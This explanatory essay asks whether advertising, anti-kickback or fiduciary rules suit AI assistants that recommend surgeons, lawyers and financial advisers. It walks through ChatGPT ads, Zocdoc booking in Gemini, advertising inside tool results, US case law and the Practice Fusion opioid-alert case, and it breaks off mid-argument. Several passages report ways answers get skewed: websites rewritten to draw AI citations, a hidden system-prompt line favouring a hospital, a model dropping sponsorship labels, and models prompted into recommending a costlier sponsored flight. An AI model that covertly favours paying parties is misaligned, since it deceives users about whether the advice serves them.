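# Professional referral and advertising rules as a template for AI recommendations

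## How AI systems recommend professionals, and who pays

An AI recommendation is an AI system's answer that names at least one professional or firm for the user to consider. People increasingly ask for them. EMARKETER's *Gemini brings agentic healthcare booking to users with Zocdoc integration* reports that in January 2026, 28% of consumers who used AI for health information were using it to look for places to get care. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

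Three kinds of rules govern people who refer clients to doctors, lawyers or financial advisers for a living. Advertising rules require a paid message to be true and recognizable as paid. Anti-kickback rules forbid paying someone to refer clients or patients. Fiduciary rules require an adviser to serve the client's interest with loyalty and care. Which of these suits an AI system depends largely on how a professional's name gets into its answers and who gains from that.

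A referral is the act of directing a particular person to a particular professional, though each body of law defines it somewhat differently. A lead generator is a business that sells professionals the details of potential clients, such as a website that asks visitors about their car accident and sells the replies to law firms. A recommender has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain from advice that may not be best for the person advised. A sponsored recommendation is one whose appearance, wording or order depends on a payment or other benefit to the recommender. The organic answer, a phrase OpenAI used in its launch post *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), is the part of a reply that the operator (the company running the system) says no advertiser has paid for or influenced. Users cannot check this claim from the screen.

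### Three routes to a name

Suppose a driver in Ohio hurts her knee in a car crash. She asks an AI assistant for a knee surgeon, an injury lawyer and then, because she expects a settlement, a financial adviser. The assistant can get names in three ways, and it may combine them in one reply.

The simplest source of a recommendation is the model's memory. Developers train a language model on a large body of text, from which it learns statistical associations between words, including associations between "knee surgeon", "Ohio" and certain surnames. It can then produce a name that fits the request without looking anything up. A surgeon who appears often in newspapers and on hospital websites has an advantage over an equally skilled one who does not, and sometimes the model names a surgeon who does not exist. Outsiders cannot easily buy a place in this process, but the operator could sell one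 because it controls both the training and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A line in that prompt favouring one hospital could bias the answer, and the user would not see that line.

The second route is web search. The assistant turns the question into search queries, retrieves some pages and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from it. Money can influence that answer long before the driver types anything. A law firm can pay a consultant to rework its website so that AI systems pick it up more often, a practice known as generative engine optimization. If a page that ranks injury lawyers sells its top places, the assistant can repeat the paid ranking, while its operator earns nothing from the sale and may not know about it. Some businesses already write openly for AI systems. Zocdoc, a US service for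 booking medical appointments, publishes a page of company facts, *Structured Information for AI Systems*, for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants.

On the third route, the assistant queries a partner's directory or booking service. Zocdoc, for example, became the first health-appointments partner of Google's Gemini app in August 2026, according to HLTH's *Zocdoc and Google Bring Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking to Gemini* (2026). An adult in the US describes the care they need, Gemini searches Zocdoc's marketplace for providers with open appointments, and the user books without leaving the chat. Zocdoc has more than 200,000 providers, according to Fred Pennic's *Zocdoc Partners with Google Gemini for Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking* (2026), but even an excellent surgeon who isn't in its network cannot come up this way.

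The professionals pay on this route. Zocdoc tells doctors that they become bookable in Gemini automatically, and that its "standard booking fees apply" when a patient finds them by searching there. Google has since opened a preview in which more than 50 partner apps plug into Search and Gemini. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini* that Google's announcement left out both the fees and how it ranks the apps.

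Payment can also be hidden in the tools an assistant uses. Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling a tool and reading the result. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly reachable MCP endpoints in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 579 of them, or 0.57%. The ads were hard to recognise. Only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the study looked for, which included the advertiser's name and the commercial relationship. Where the study could identify who had inserted an ad, it was nearly always the tool's operator, usually through an affiliate link that earns a commission. Even a clear label first reaches the model as input text, and the model may drop it from the reply. The study covered tools of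 every kind and gives no separate rate for directories of professionals. Its count is a lower bound because it did not include tools behind a login.

### What the operators sell and what they promise

A professional's name can also appear in ad space that the operator sells beside the answer. The search company Perplexity began testing ads in 2024, and Microsoft added them to its Copilot assistant a few months later, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", started its own test in the US on 9 February 2026. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, and the programme covered 89 countries.

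ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its replies to adults on the Free and Go plans. In its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" a response. The system that selects ads does use the conversation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it converts the chat's context into search queries and numerical representations, uses them to find possible matches, and has a language model nominate candidates. OpenAI then weighs relevance against advertisers' bids. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) describe the sale as a second-price auction, in which the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid, with advertisers paying per thousand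 displays or per click.

An audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that ads appear below the generated text and separate from it, as OpenAI says they do. Outsiders cannot as easily check whether payment affects the text itself, and on that point they have only OpenAI's assurance. OpenAI's specific guarantees also concern advertisers, while for its own partners and products the company makes only a general pledge that answers stay "independent and unbiased".

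OpenAI's rules on which professionals may buy these ads, and where the ads may run, have changed quickly. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics, including health. In April 2026 it stopped blocking medical, legal and financial advice contexts by default. In August it opened the programme to US legal services, so earlier press reports, such as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, still describe a ban on them. The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* treats the driver's three requests as follows.

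| Request | Who may advertise in the US | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee surgeon | Hospitals and urgent care centres that OpenAI approves case by case | No ads for invasive or high-risk procedures |
| Injury lawyer | Licensed lawyers, with personal injury work expressly included | OpenAI may ask for proof of licence or good standing |
| Financial adviser | Financial planning and investment firms that OpenAI approves case by case | No ads for debt settlement, credit repair or alternative investments such as bullion |

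So a hospital may advertise to her, but an ad for knee replacement itself would presumably not be allowed. Whether she sees any ad depends on how she asks her questions. OpenAI still keeps ads out of sensitive personal conversations, such as those about a user's serious health condition, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship, though a passing mention does not necessarily rule out an ad. A bare request for orthopaedic surgeons in Columbus could probably carry an ad, but probably not if it came at the end of a long account of pain and unpaid bills. OpenAI gives no threshold, and it leaves most of the reviewing to automated systems.

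Two other clauses in OpenAI's advertising policy bear on recommendations. Before collecting personal information, an advertiser that connects users with third-party providers, such as a lead generator, must clearly disclose that role and say that another business will provide the service. Since September, the policy has also stated explicitly that OpenAI may decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position.

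The marketing-software firm SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in July 2026 and saw ads on 28.69% of those it classed as healthcare, Search Engine Journal reported. SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, used shopping-style queries, so the figure does not measure how often ads reach people describing their own illness. In November 2026 the healthcare marketing company WebMD Ignite announced a ChatGPT advertising service for eligible US health systems, developed with OpenAI. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Jasmine Pennic, 2026) reports that the first campaigns include one for cardiology at an academic medical centre, testing different messages, locations and conversational contexts. WebMD Ignite runs the campaigns, while OpenAI alone decides which advertisers qualify, which ads to approve and when they appear.

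Google places ads closer to the answer. In its AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search pages, ads can run above the summary, below it and, in some markets, within it, as Qiu and Mei found in Google's documentation. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, also shows labelled ads. In October 2026 Google extended these to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, according to Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. By December a job listing at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, pointed to ads that draw on Gemini conversations, according to Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, though a job listing is only evidence of intent.

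As of May 2026, Microsoft placed Copilot's ads below the answer, with a line explaining how they related to the conversation. Perplexity said that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products. Meta used people's conversations with its assistant to personalise ads elsewhere on its platforms, but had not disclosed any paid placement inside the chat.

Anthropic, by contrast, commits in *Claude is a space to think* to keeping its assistant, Claude, free of sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on replies and third-party product placements that users did not ask for. It argues that if a user mentions trouble sleeping, an ad-funded assistant has a reason to look for a chance to sell something as well as for the cause, and the user cannot tell which motive produced a suggestion. It also argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward keeping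 people in the chat for longer. Anthropic earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts instead. It says it may reconsider, and promises to be open about its reasons if it does. It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings at the user's request, but the commitment does not address the fees that a booking service might charge the professionals it lists.

### One request, five arrangements

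The driver's three questions can therefore get the same names for quite different reasons. Five arrangements cover most of the ground.

(A) A labelled ad appears below the answer, as in ChatGPT now. The reply names some surgeons, and a hospital's sponsored card appears beneath it. A law firm and a financial planning firm buy the same space under the other two replies.

(B) A professional pays a fee per booking, and the assistant lists only professionals who have agreed to pay, though none of them pays for a higher place. Zocdoc's service in Gemini comes close to this for the surgeon. If Zocdoc keeps the whole fee, it is debatable whether Google, whose assistant shows the surgeon's name, receives any benefit for the recommendation.

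(C) A payment buys a more prominent or favourable mention within the answer. An injury lawyer who paid is listed first or described more warmly, in prose that looks like the rest of the reply. Qiu and Mei knew of no deployed system that publicly documents an auction for such text, though researchers have designed several. Models would probably favour paying professionals if prompted to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently prompted, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price.

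(D) The AI recommends someone from a business that the operator owns or partners with. For example, the financial adviser might work for a brokerage in which the operator holds a stake. No one pays for the recommendation itself, but the operator has a conflict of interest. Putting such a business ahead of equal or better rivals is called self-preferencing. These arrangements can overlap. Zocdoc, for example, is Google's partner and also collects booking fees.

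(E) Nobody pays the operator, but the answer is still skewed. The model may favour a famous hospital because its training text mentioned that hospital often, or it may list a law firm first because the firm filled its website with pages written to attract AI systems. The law firm gains from this, though the operator may not. Qiu and Mei treat deliberate steering by outsiders as a platform security problem, but would address paid advertising with disclosure and self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement.

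## The case for advertising rules: truthful claims and clear labels

Advertising rules are the most permissive of the three kinds. Applied to AI recommendations, they would let a surgeon, law firm or financial planner pay to appear in an assistant's reply, provided that every claim was true and the user could see that someone had paid. Arrangement (A), the labelled ad below the answer, would be lawful, and so would arrangement (C), a paid mention inside the answer, if it were clearly labelled as paid. The case for these rules draws on American history. For generations, doctors and lawyers were almost entirely banned from advertising. In the 1970s, regulators and courts replaced the bans with rules against deception, mainly because the bans made it harder for people to find and compare professionals.

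### How the bans ended

Medical ethics kept American physicians from advertising as early as 1847, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Advertising ophthalmology truthful and ethical*. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' association, stated the rule in its 1957 code: "He should not solicit patients." In December 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, filed a complaint that treated the code as a restraint of trade. According to Time's *Antitrust Three by the FTC*, the AMA replied that ads would not necessarily lower fees and certainly would not tell patients about the quality of care.

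The FTC's 1979 order required the AMA to stop restricting its members' advertising, and a federal appeals court enforced it with small changes in *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). The AMA could still act against claims it reasonably believed to be deceptive, and against uninvited, in-person solicitation of patients vulnerable to undue influence. One judge dissented, arguing that the AMA had already begun rewriting its code and that the FTC was "beating a dead horse". The Supreme Court divided equally in 1982, which left the order standing.

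The FTC also had evidence on prices from a 1980 study in which its economists compared optometrists in cities where some advertised with those in cities that banned advertising. According to the FTC's history of the case, prices were lower where there was advertising, and quality was about the same, as measured by the thoroughness of the exam, the accuracy of the prescription and the workmanship of the glasses. This rebuts the AMA's argument about fees, at least for a fairly standard service whose results a customer can judge within days. It may not apply to a knee operation, which is neither standard nor easy to judge. The study also did not refute the AMA's other point, that patients cannot tell from an ad who is good, because it found only that advertising did not make care worse.

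Lawyers won the right to advertise under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1974 John Bates and Van O'Steen opened a "legal clinic" in Phoenix for people of moderate income who did not qualify for legal aid. They took only routine cases, kept fees low and relied on volume. After two years they concluded that the clinic would not survive unless they advertised its prices. Their newspaper ad offered an uncontested divorce for $175 plus a $20 court fee, and a name change for $95. Arizona banned lawyers from advertising in newspapers, and its supreme court censured both men. In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the state could not suppress the ad.

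The majority rejected all six of the state bar's justifications for its ban. The bar argued that ads mislead because they leave out a lawyer's skill. The majority replied that it was odd to deny people some relevant information because they could not have all of it, and that more disclosure was the better remedy. The bar also argued that ads would stir up lawsuits, and the majority responded with the profession's own figures. The American Bar Association (ABA) had admitted that lawyers were not adequately serving the middle 70% of the population. In an ABA survey, nearly 79% of respondents agreed, strongly or slightly, that people avoid lawyers because they cannot tell which are competent. Another study found that middle-class consumers overestimated the fee for a simple will by 91%. The majority also thought the ban protected established lawyers, since a newcomer who cannot advertise needs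 years to build up contacts.

A footnote in the opinion discusses reputation, an alternative to advertising that resembles an AI recommendation. When clients choose by reputation, a lawyer's future business depends partly on how well he serves his present clients. The majority accepted this benefit but doubted that reputation still worked in large cities, where few people know any lawyer's record. An AI assistant that could read reviews, disciplinary records and court filings might make it work there again. If so, letting lawyers pay for a place in the answer would make the answer less informative, a harm that newspaper ads never caused.

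The dissenters thought the majority had overestimated how much clients know. Justice Powell argued that even an uncontested divorce can prove complicated. Chief Justice Burger argued that clients rarely know in advance which services they need, so incomplete information could be worse than none. The driver in Ohio has that problem. She asked for a surgeon, but her knee may need only physiotherapy, which she would not learn from a surgeon's ad. Burger also doubted that the profession's disciplinary bodies, which he considered too weak already, could police thousands of ads.

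*Bates* covered only the prices of routine services. The majority did not rule on claims about quality, which it thought hard to measure or verify, or on approaches to clients in person, such as "at the hospital room or the accident site". A year later, in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association*, the Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had sought out a young crash victim in hospital. A chat with an assistant resembles a newspaper advertisement because the driver can open and close it when she likes, but it also resembles an approach in person because the assistant responds to what she tells it and can keep pressing a suggestion. OpenAI's rule against ads in sensitive personal conversations roughly follows the Court's distinction between advertising and soliciting clients in person.

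### The Central Hudson test

In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Court turned this reasoning into a general test for limits on commercial speech. New York had ordered its electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity, at first because of a fuel shortage and later to save energy. The Court examined the ban in four steps.

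1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. Speech that fails here has no protection, and the government may ban it. The utility's ads passed.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting the speech. Saving energy and keeping electricity rates fair both qualified.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest. The ban did this for energy saving, because advertising raises demand, but its effect on fair rates was too speculative to count.
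4. The restriction must go no further than the interest requires. The ban failed, because it also suppressed ads for efficient devices such as heat pumps. New York had not shown that a narrower rule would be inadequate either. It could, for example, have required the ads to state how efficient and expensive the service was.

Suppose Ohio banned all paid promotion of surgeons in AI assistants. A truthful, labelled hospital ad beneath the answer would pass the first step, so the state would have to defend its ban at the other three. Protecting patients is surely a substantial interest. But without evidence that labels fail, the state would struggle at the fourth step to explain why a label was not enough. Paid promotion hidden in the answer's text would be easier to ban. If a court found it misleading at the first step, Ohio could prohibit it outright.

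The test therefore steers lawmakers towards labels, and the Court has made labels easier still to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), another case about an Ohio lawyer, it allowed states to require factual disclosures in advertising that are reasonably related to preventing deception. (Whether an assistant's unpaid prose has free-speech protection of its own is a separate dispute.)

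### What a professional may now claim

The AMA now takes nearly the position that the FTC forced on it. The AMA's *Advertising & Publicity* (2022), an opinion in its code of ethics, allows restrictions on physicians' advertising only when they are needed to protect the public from deception. A doctor may advertise in any medium. Claims about experience, competence and quality need factual support, and the doctor must have a reasonable basis for a claim before using it. The AMA considers patients' testimonials risky because they tend to deceive when they do not match the results similar patients generally get. It is also wary of claims to a unique skill, because physicians have a duty to share medical advances and so will seldom have one.

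State law enforces similar standards with penalties. In California, *Business and Professions Code Section 651* (2023) makes it a crime for licensed health professionals to spread false or misleading statements about their services in any public communication, including the internet and directories. Professionals who claim to be better than others need objective scientific evidence. Advertised prices must be exact, so "as low as" is illegal. The state can suspend or revoke the licence of a professional who breaks these rules, and can fine a doctor up to $10,000 for each knowing and intentional violation.

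One clause in section 651 bars a licensed professional from paying "a representative of the press, radio, television, or other communication medium" for publicity unless the publicity discloses the payment. A California surgeon who secretly paid for a favourable mention in an AI assistant's answer would probably break that rule, if a court counted the assistant's operator as a representative of a communication medium. The surgeon, not the operator, would be committing the offence, because the section applies only to licensees.

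In the UK, the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, requires in *Good medical practice* that the information in their advertisements be factual and checkable. The advertisements must also not exploit patients' vulnerability or lack of medical knowledge. The ABA's Model Rule 7.1 sets a similar standard for American lawyers, who must not make false or misleading statements about themselves or their services, including statements that mislead by omission.

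Australia has a stricter rule on testimonials. The *Guidelines for advertising a regulated health service* from Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, forbid them all in advertising, even if they are true. The government proposed lifting the ban in 2022, but the Queensland Parliament, which enacts changes to the national law, dropped the proposal before passing the bill that October (King & Wood Mallesons, *Keep your (health services) opinions to yourself!*). The maximum fine has since risen twelvefold, to A$60,000 per offence for an individual and A$120,000 for a company, and the increase has applied nationwide since July 2024.

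The Australian law also applies more widely than California's. It binds anyone who advertises a health service, and Ahpra considers anyone who controls all or part of the content an advertiser. Patients can still discuss their experiences in forums that the clinic does not control. An assistant could presumably repeat a patient's praise for a surgeon in an unpaid answer. But the same sentence in a paid mention would look like an illegal testimonial, and the operator that generated it might be liable alongside the surgeon.

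All these rules depend on somebody being able to read the ad before the public does. Under the AMA's opinion, the physician should establish in advance that the message is truthful, both in what it states and in what it implies. A hospital can do that for the fixed text of a sponsored card, but not if the model writes a new description of the surgeon for each user, because nobody at the hospital sees it first. One user may read that the surgeon "specializes in knees", and another that she is "the best choice for you", a claim that would need scientific evidence in California. Paid prose inside the answer is therefore hard to reconcile with existing rules on professional advertising, even when it is labeled.

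### Rules on paid rankings

Other advertising rules apply to the business that publishes the list. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices by almost any company. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The law covers omissions as well as false statements. The FTC's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, apply this standard to people and businesses that recommend products. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that might change how much weight the endorsement carries. A family or business tie can be enough to require disclosure, even without payment.

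The FTC applied this reasoning to rankings in its 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told consumers that its rankings were objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that it sold the positions and that lenders could move up by paying more. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it produced its rankings. The FTC brought the case against the website rather than the lenders, and it did not have to show that any of the loans was bad.

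In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to assistants. They argue that users commonly assume an assistant's replies are more or less objective, so a paid recommendation without a clear disclosure would deceive them. FTC staff took much the same view in 2013 letters to search companies. They wrote that users must be able to tell paid results from unpaid ones whatever form search takes, and that a service that reads its results aloud should read the disclosure aloud too. In a May 2023 blog post on generative AI, they wrote that people should know when a reply steers them to a website, service provider or product because of a commercial relationship. Staff letters and posts show how the agency reads the law, but they do not bind companies as an order does.

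In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to describe how they run companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement. The inquiry is mainly about children and teenagers, and it set no rule for ads.

The European Union has written the principle into law. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has long classed unlabelled advertorials (paid articles in the style of journalism) as misleading. Since May 2022 it has also banned search results that do not clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The directive lists this practice as unfair in all circumstances, so a consumer does not have to prove that it misled anyone. It defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, by whatever technical means, and "products" includes services. That definition could cover the order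 of names in a paragraph written by an AI assistant, though a court would first have to accept that a question typed to an assistant is an "online search query".

The EU rule has a gap that matters for booking services. The 2019 directive that introduced it explains that a higher commission in return for a higher position counts as payment for ranking, while a general listing fee does not. In arrangement (B), the fee per booking, the operator would probably have nothing to disclose under this ban, even though only surgeons who agree to pay the fee can appear.

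### What paid names would offer users

The arguments that succeeded in the 1970s apply quite well to AI systems. The people in the ABA's survey could not tell which lawyers were competent, which is presumably why many people now ask an assistant. From a truthful ad, the driver can learn about a nearby clinic, what a consultation costs and whether it has an appointment this week. The model's training text may contain none of this.

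The competition argument for allowing advertising may be even stronger for AI than it was for newspapers. A surgeon who opened her practice last year has no quick way to get into a model's training text, but she can buy a labelled ad tomorrow. The FTC similarly argued that the AMA's advertising ban hurt health maintenance organizations most, because they were then an unfamiliar kind of health plan and needed to explain themselves to the public. However, an established hospital can usually outbid a new practice for ad space. The majority in *Bates* also found the net effect on prices hard to estimate, since advertising adds to a lawyer's costs while competition pushes fees down.

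Advertising rules are also comparatively easy to administer. A regulator has to establish whether a claim is true, whether there was a payment and whether the user could see the label, but doesn't have to decide who the best knee surgeon in Columbus is. The agencies and statutes already exist, and such rules are more likely than a ban to survive a constitutional challenge.

Rules that are easy to follow still need enforcing, and the record for labels on the web is poor. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, collected 186,000 ad addresses from news websites over five months. They found more than 10,000 instances of ads leading to what they call problematic advertorials, served on 193 sites. Many of these pages carried a disclaimer, but their publishers had made it easy to miss with small type, faint colours or awkward placement, and often worded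 it in harder language than the rest of the page. About 44% of the advertorials dealt with sensitive topics such as health products and supplements. The study looked for pages with signs of deception, so it does not measure how often ordinary advertisers comply. Its findings show that deceptive ads can get past label rules in large numbers on well-known publications, even where regulators have required clear labels for years.

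### Whose choice the rules reach

The main objection to treating AI recommendations as advertising is that most of these rules govern what the advertiser says, while what matters to the user is whom the assistant picks. The driver's assistant might name three surgeons, all of whom paid, and give their real qualifications and exact prices in a labeled reply. Neither the AMA's opinion nor section 651 would require any correction. But she would not learn from accurate statements about these three that the assistant left out a fourth surgeon, with better results for her kind of injury, because he did not pay.

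Supporters of advertising rules can reply that the rules on paid rankings do cover the choice of what to recommend. LendEDU's offence was the order of its list and what it told people about that order, and the FTC could have brought the case even if everything LendEDU said about the lenders had been accurate. If OpenAI began selling places in ChatGPT's answers while still promising that ads do not influence them, the FTC could likewise treat that promise as deceptive. The endorsement guides might also cover arrangement (D), in which the assistant recommends a brokerage that its operator partly owns, because users would not expect the connection and would probably discount the advice if they knew of it.

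That reply is incomplete. LendEDU broke the law because it sold positions in a list it called objective, and a site that clearly states that it ranks by payment can keep doing so. An operator could likewise satisfy the FTC and the EU by conspicuously disclosing that surgeons pay for their position, and still send the driver to whoever paid most. Advertising rules entitle her to know about the payment but do not require the operator to look for a better surgeon. In arrangement (E), where the operator receives nothing, there is usually no payment to disclose.

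## The case for anti-kickback rules: no payment for referrals

US health law is much stricter about paid recommendations than advertising law. Under the Anti-Kickback Statute, a knee surgeon who pays someone to send her Medicare patients commits a felony, and so does the person who takes the money. Telling the patient about the payment does not make it legal, because the statute covers payments made "overtly or covertly". Applied to AI recommendations in general, this principle would forbid arrangement (C), the paid mention inside the answer, however clearly it was labeled. It might also forbid arrangement (B), the fee per booking.

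Congress wrote the anti-kickback statute to protect more than patients. According to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *The Hanlester Network* (1991), the statute also protects Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, from the costs and abuses that follow when a provider's self-interest affects decisions about care. A label disclosing the payment may warn the patient, but it does not help the taxpayers who cover the bill or the surgeon who lost a patient because he refused to pay for the referral.

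### What the statute forbids

The Social Security Administration's *Criminal Penalties for Acts Involving Federal Health Care Programs* applies both to whoever asks for or receives payment for a referral and to whoever offers or makes that payment. A prosecutor has to prove five things.

The first is remuneration, meaning anything of value, in cash or in kind. A hospital that pays an assistant's operator for each booking clearly provides it. A chain of clinics that gives the operator free scheduling data in exchange for good placement probably does too. Even investment profits can count, so regulators wrote a safe harbor for some of them.

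The payment must also be meant to induce or reward a referral or recommendation. A hospital that buys 10,000 subscriptions to an AI assistant for its staff breaks no law unless part of the bargain is better treatment in the answers that patients see.

Third, the rules cover payment for much more than a doctor's referral, including payment for "arranging for or recommending" the purchase or order of any service that a federal programme may pay for. An assistant that names a surgeon comes close to "recommending" in the ordinary sense, and one that also books the appointment arguably arranges for the care.

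Fourth, the defendant must have acted knowingly and willfully. The evidence would concern the managers who agreed to the fee and what they thought they were selling, so a prosecutor would not have to find an intention inside the model. Since 2010 a defendant need not have known about this particular statute, though courts generally still require some awareness of acting unlawfully. If a model favours a famous hospital only because its training text favoured that hospital, as in arrangement (E), there was no payment and no one acted knowingly and willfully.

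Finally, the statute applies only to services that a federal health programme might pay for. If the Ohio driver's employer insures her, the statute does not apply to her knee operation, and it never applies to her lawyer or financial adviser. An assistant often does not know who will pay, but an operator that sold places in its answers about surgeons could expect many of the people asking to be on Medicare.

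Each violation carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services can also impose civil penalties and exclude offenders from federal programmes without a criminal trial.

### One bad purpose is enough

Payments often have an innocent purpose as well as a suspect one. The leading case on such payments is *United States v. Greber* (1985), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Greber was a cardiologist whose company supplied Holter monitors, devices that record a patient's heartbeat for about a day. The company billed Medicare and passed 40% of the payment, up to $65 per patient, to the doctor who ordered the test.

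Greber called this an "interpretation fee", but some doctors received it when he had evaluated the recording himself, and it was more than Medicare allowed for such work. He had also testified in an earlier civil case that a doctor who didn't get the fee "wouldn't be using our service".

He argued that paying a doctor for real work is a crime only if the sole purpose is to gain referrals. The court disagreed, noting that Congress had added the words "any remuneration" to the ban in 1977 and that "remunerate" ordinarily means to pay for a service. It therefore held that a payment is illegal if one purpose is to induce referrals, even if it also compensates the doctor for work. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Adopts One Purpose Test Under Federal Health Care Anti-Kickback Statute* reports that five federal appeals courts had adopted this one-purpose test by 2011.

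Suppose a booking company pays an assistant's operator for every completed appointment and calls the fee a charge for software integration. Under *Greber*, if the company also paid to have the assistant send it patients, it could not defend the fee by showing that the integration was real and worth the price.

### The safe harbor for referral services

A ban this broad would cover many harmless arrangements, so regulators have issued safe harbors. A payment that meets every condition of a safe harbor is guaranteed protection. Missing a condition does not make the payment criminal, but it leaves the parties to argue about their intent. The safe harbor for referral services, 42 CFR 1001.952(f), has four conditions.

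| Condition | What it would mean for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| The service admits every provider who meets its qualifications | It could require a licence and board certification, but could not turn away a surgeon who has both |
| All participants pay the same fee, based only on the cost of running the service and not on federally funded referrals | No auctions, no fees per click or booking for Medicare patients, and no profit |
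| The service does not dictate how participants treat the people it sends, except that it may require normal, reduced or no charges | Easy to meet |
| Each person seeking a referral receives five disclosures, and the service keeps a signed record of them | The assistant could display the text, but a person must sign |

The five disclosures cover how the service chose its pool of participants, whether the participant paid a fee, how the service picked this participant for this person, what relationship it has with the group, and what restrictions could exclude a participant from continuing. An operator could explain how a directory sorts surgeons by distance and open appointments, but would have more trouble if a language model chose among them, since nobody can yet give a fully reliable account of why a model chose one name over another. The signature requirement is also awkward, because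 either the person seeking the referral or the individual who makes the disclosures must sign, so the driver would presumably have to sign electronically before she saw a name.

Few commercial services could survive on fees that only cover costs. Regulators allow some arrangements outside the safe harbor, including Zocdoc's booking fees, but in June 2026 the OIG declined to approve a fairly modest one. *OIG Advisory Opinion* (Baird and Bachenheimer, 2026) quotes the OIG's reasoning at length. The arrangement involved software that hospitals used to find home health agencies for patients about to go home. The software listed every agency in the region, paying or not, but only subscribers could receive and accept requests electronically, while the others had to respond by phone. Because hospitals often gave the patient to whichever agency answered first, the delay could exclude non-subscribers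 almost completely.

Agencies paid a subscription rather than a fee per patient, but the price varied with factors such as location, so it failed the safe harbor's requirement of equal fees. The OIG concluded that agencies would win patients because they had paid for the opportunity, whatever the quality of their care, and might then bill for unnecessary services to recover the expense. The payments would be illegal if the parties had the required intent. The opinion binds only the company that asked for it, and Baird and Bachenheimer note that it does not consider another safe harbor, which covers paid services under contract. Its reasoning would still raise concerns about an assistant that names every surgeon in Columbus but puts a "book now" button only beside those who pay.

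### The Practice Fusion case

The closest precedent for a paid AI recommendation involves much simpler software. Practice Fusion gave doctors a free online system for patient records, which tens of thousands of health care providers used. Part of its income came from drug companies paying for clinical decision support alerts, messages that appear during a patient's visit and suggest a test or other action. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted selling one such alert to a maker of extended-release opioids, long-acting and highly addictive painkillers.

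The two companies began talking in 2013. They discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it. By 2015 the drug maker was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion was promoting its software as a way to "influence provider behavior". Its staff estimated that an alert about pain would bring the drug maker 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," one employee instructed, referring to the return on investment. The staff did not give the drug maker the estimate in writing and planned to explain it in person instead.

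Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, the drug maker agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the drug maker's own products. Meanwhile, the drug maker's marketing staff were proposing edits, and at their request Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the change.

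The alert, which went live in July 2016, first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score. It then suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored at least four out of ten twice within three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. Finally, it prompted the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu. The menu presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and referral to a specialist. Staff at both companies had read federal guidelines, published four months earlier, that favored non-opioid treatments and advised against starting patients on extended-release opioids.

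The menu listed only real treatments and named no brand. The drug maker did not need to name one because, by its own account, it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids. An assistant's operator could do something similar with one hidden instruction to mention surgery whenever a user complains of knee pain, and a reader checking the answer for false claims might find none.

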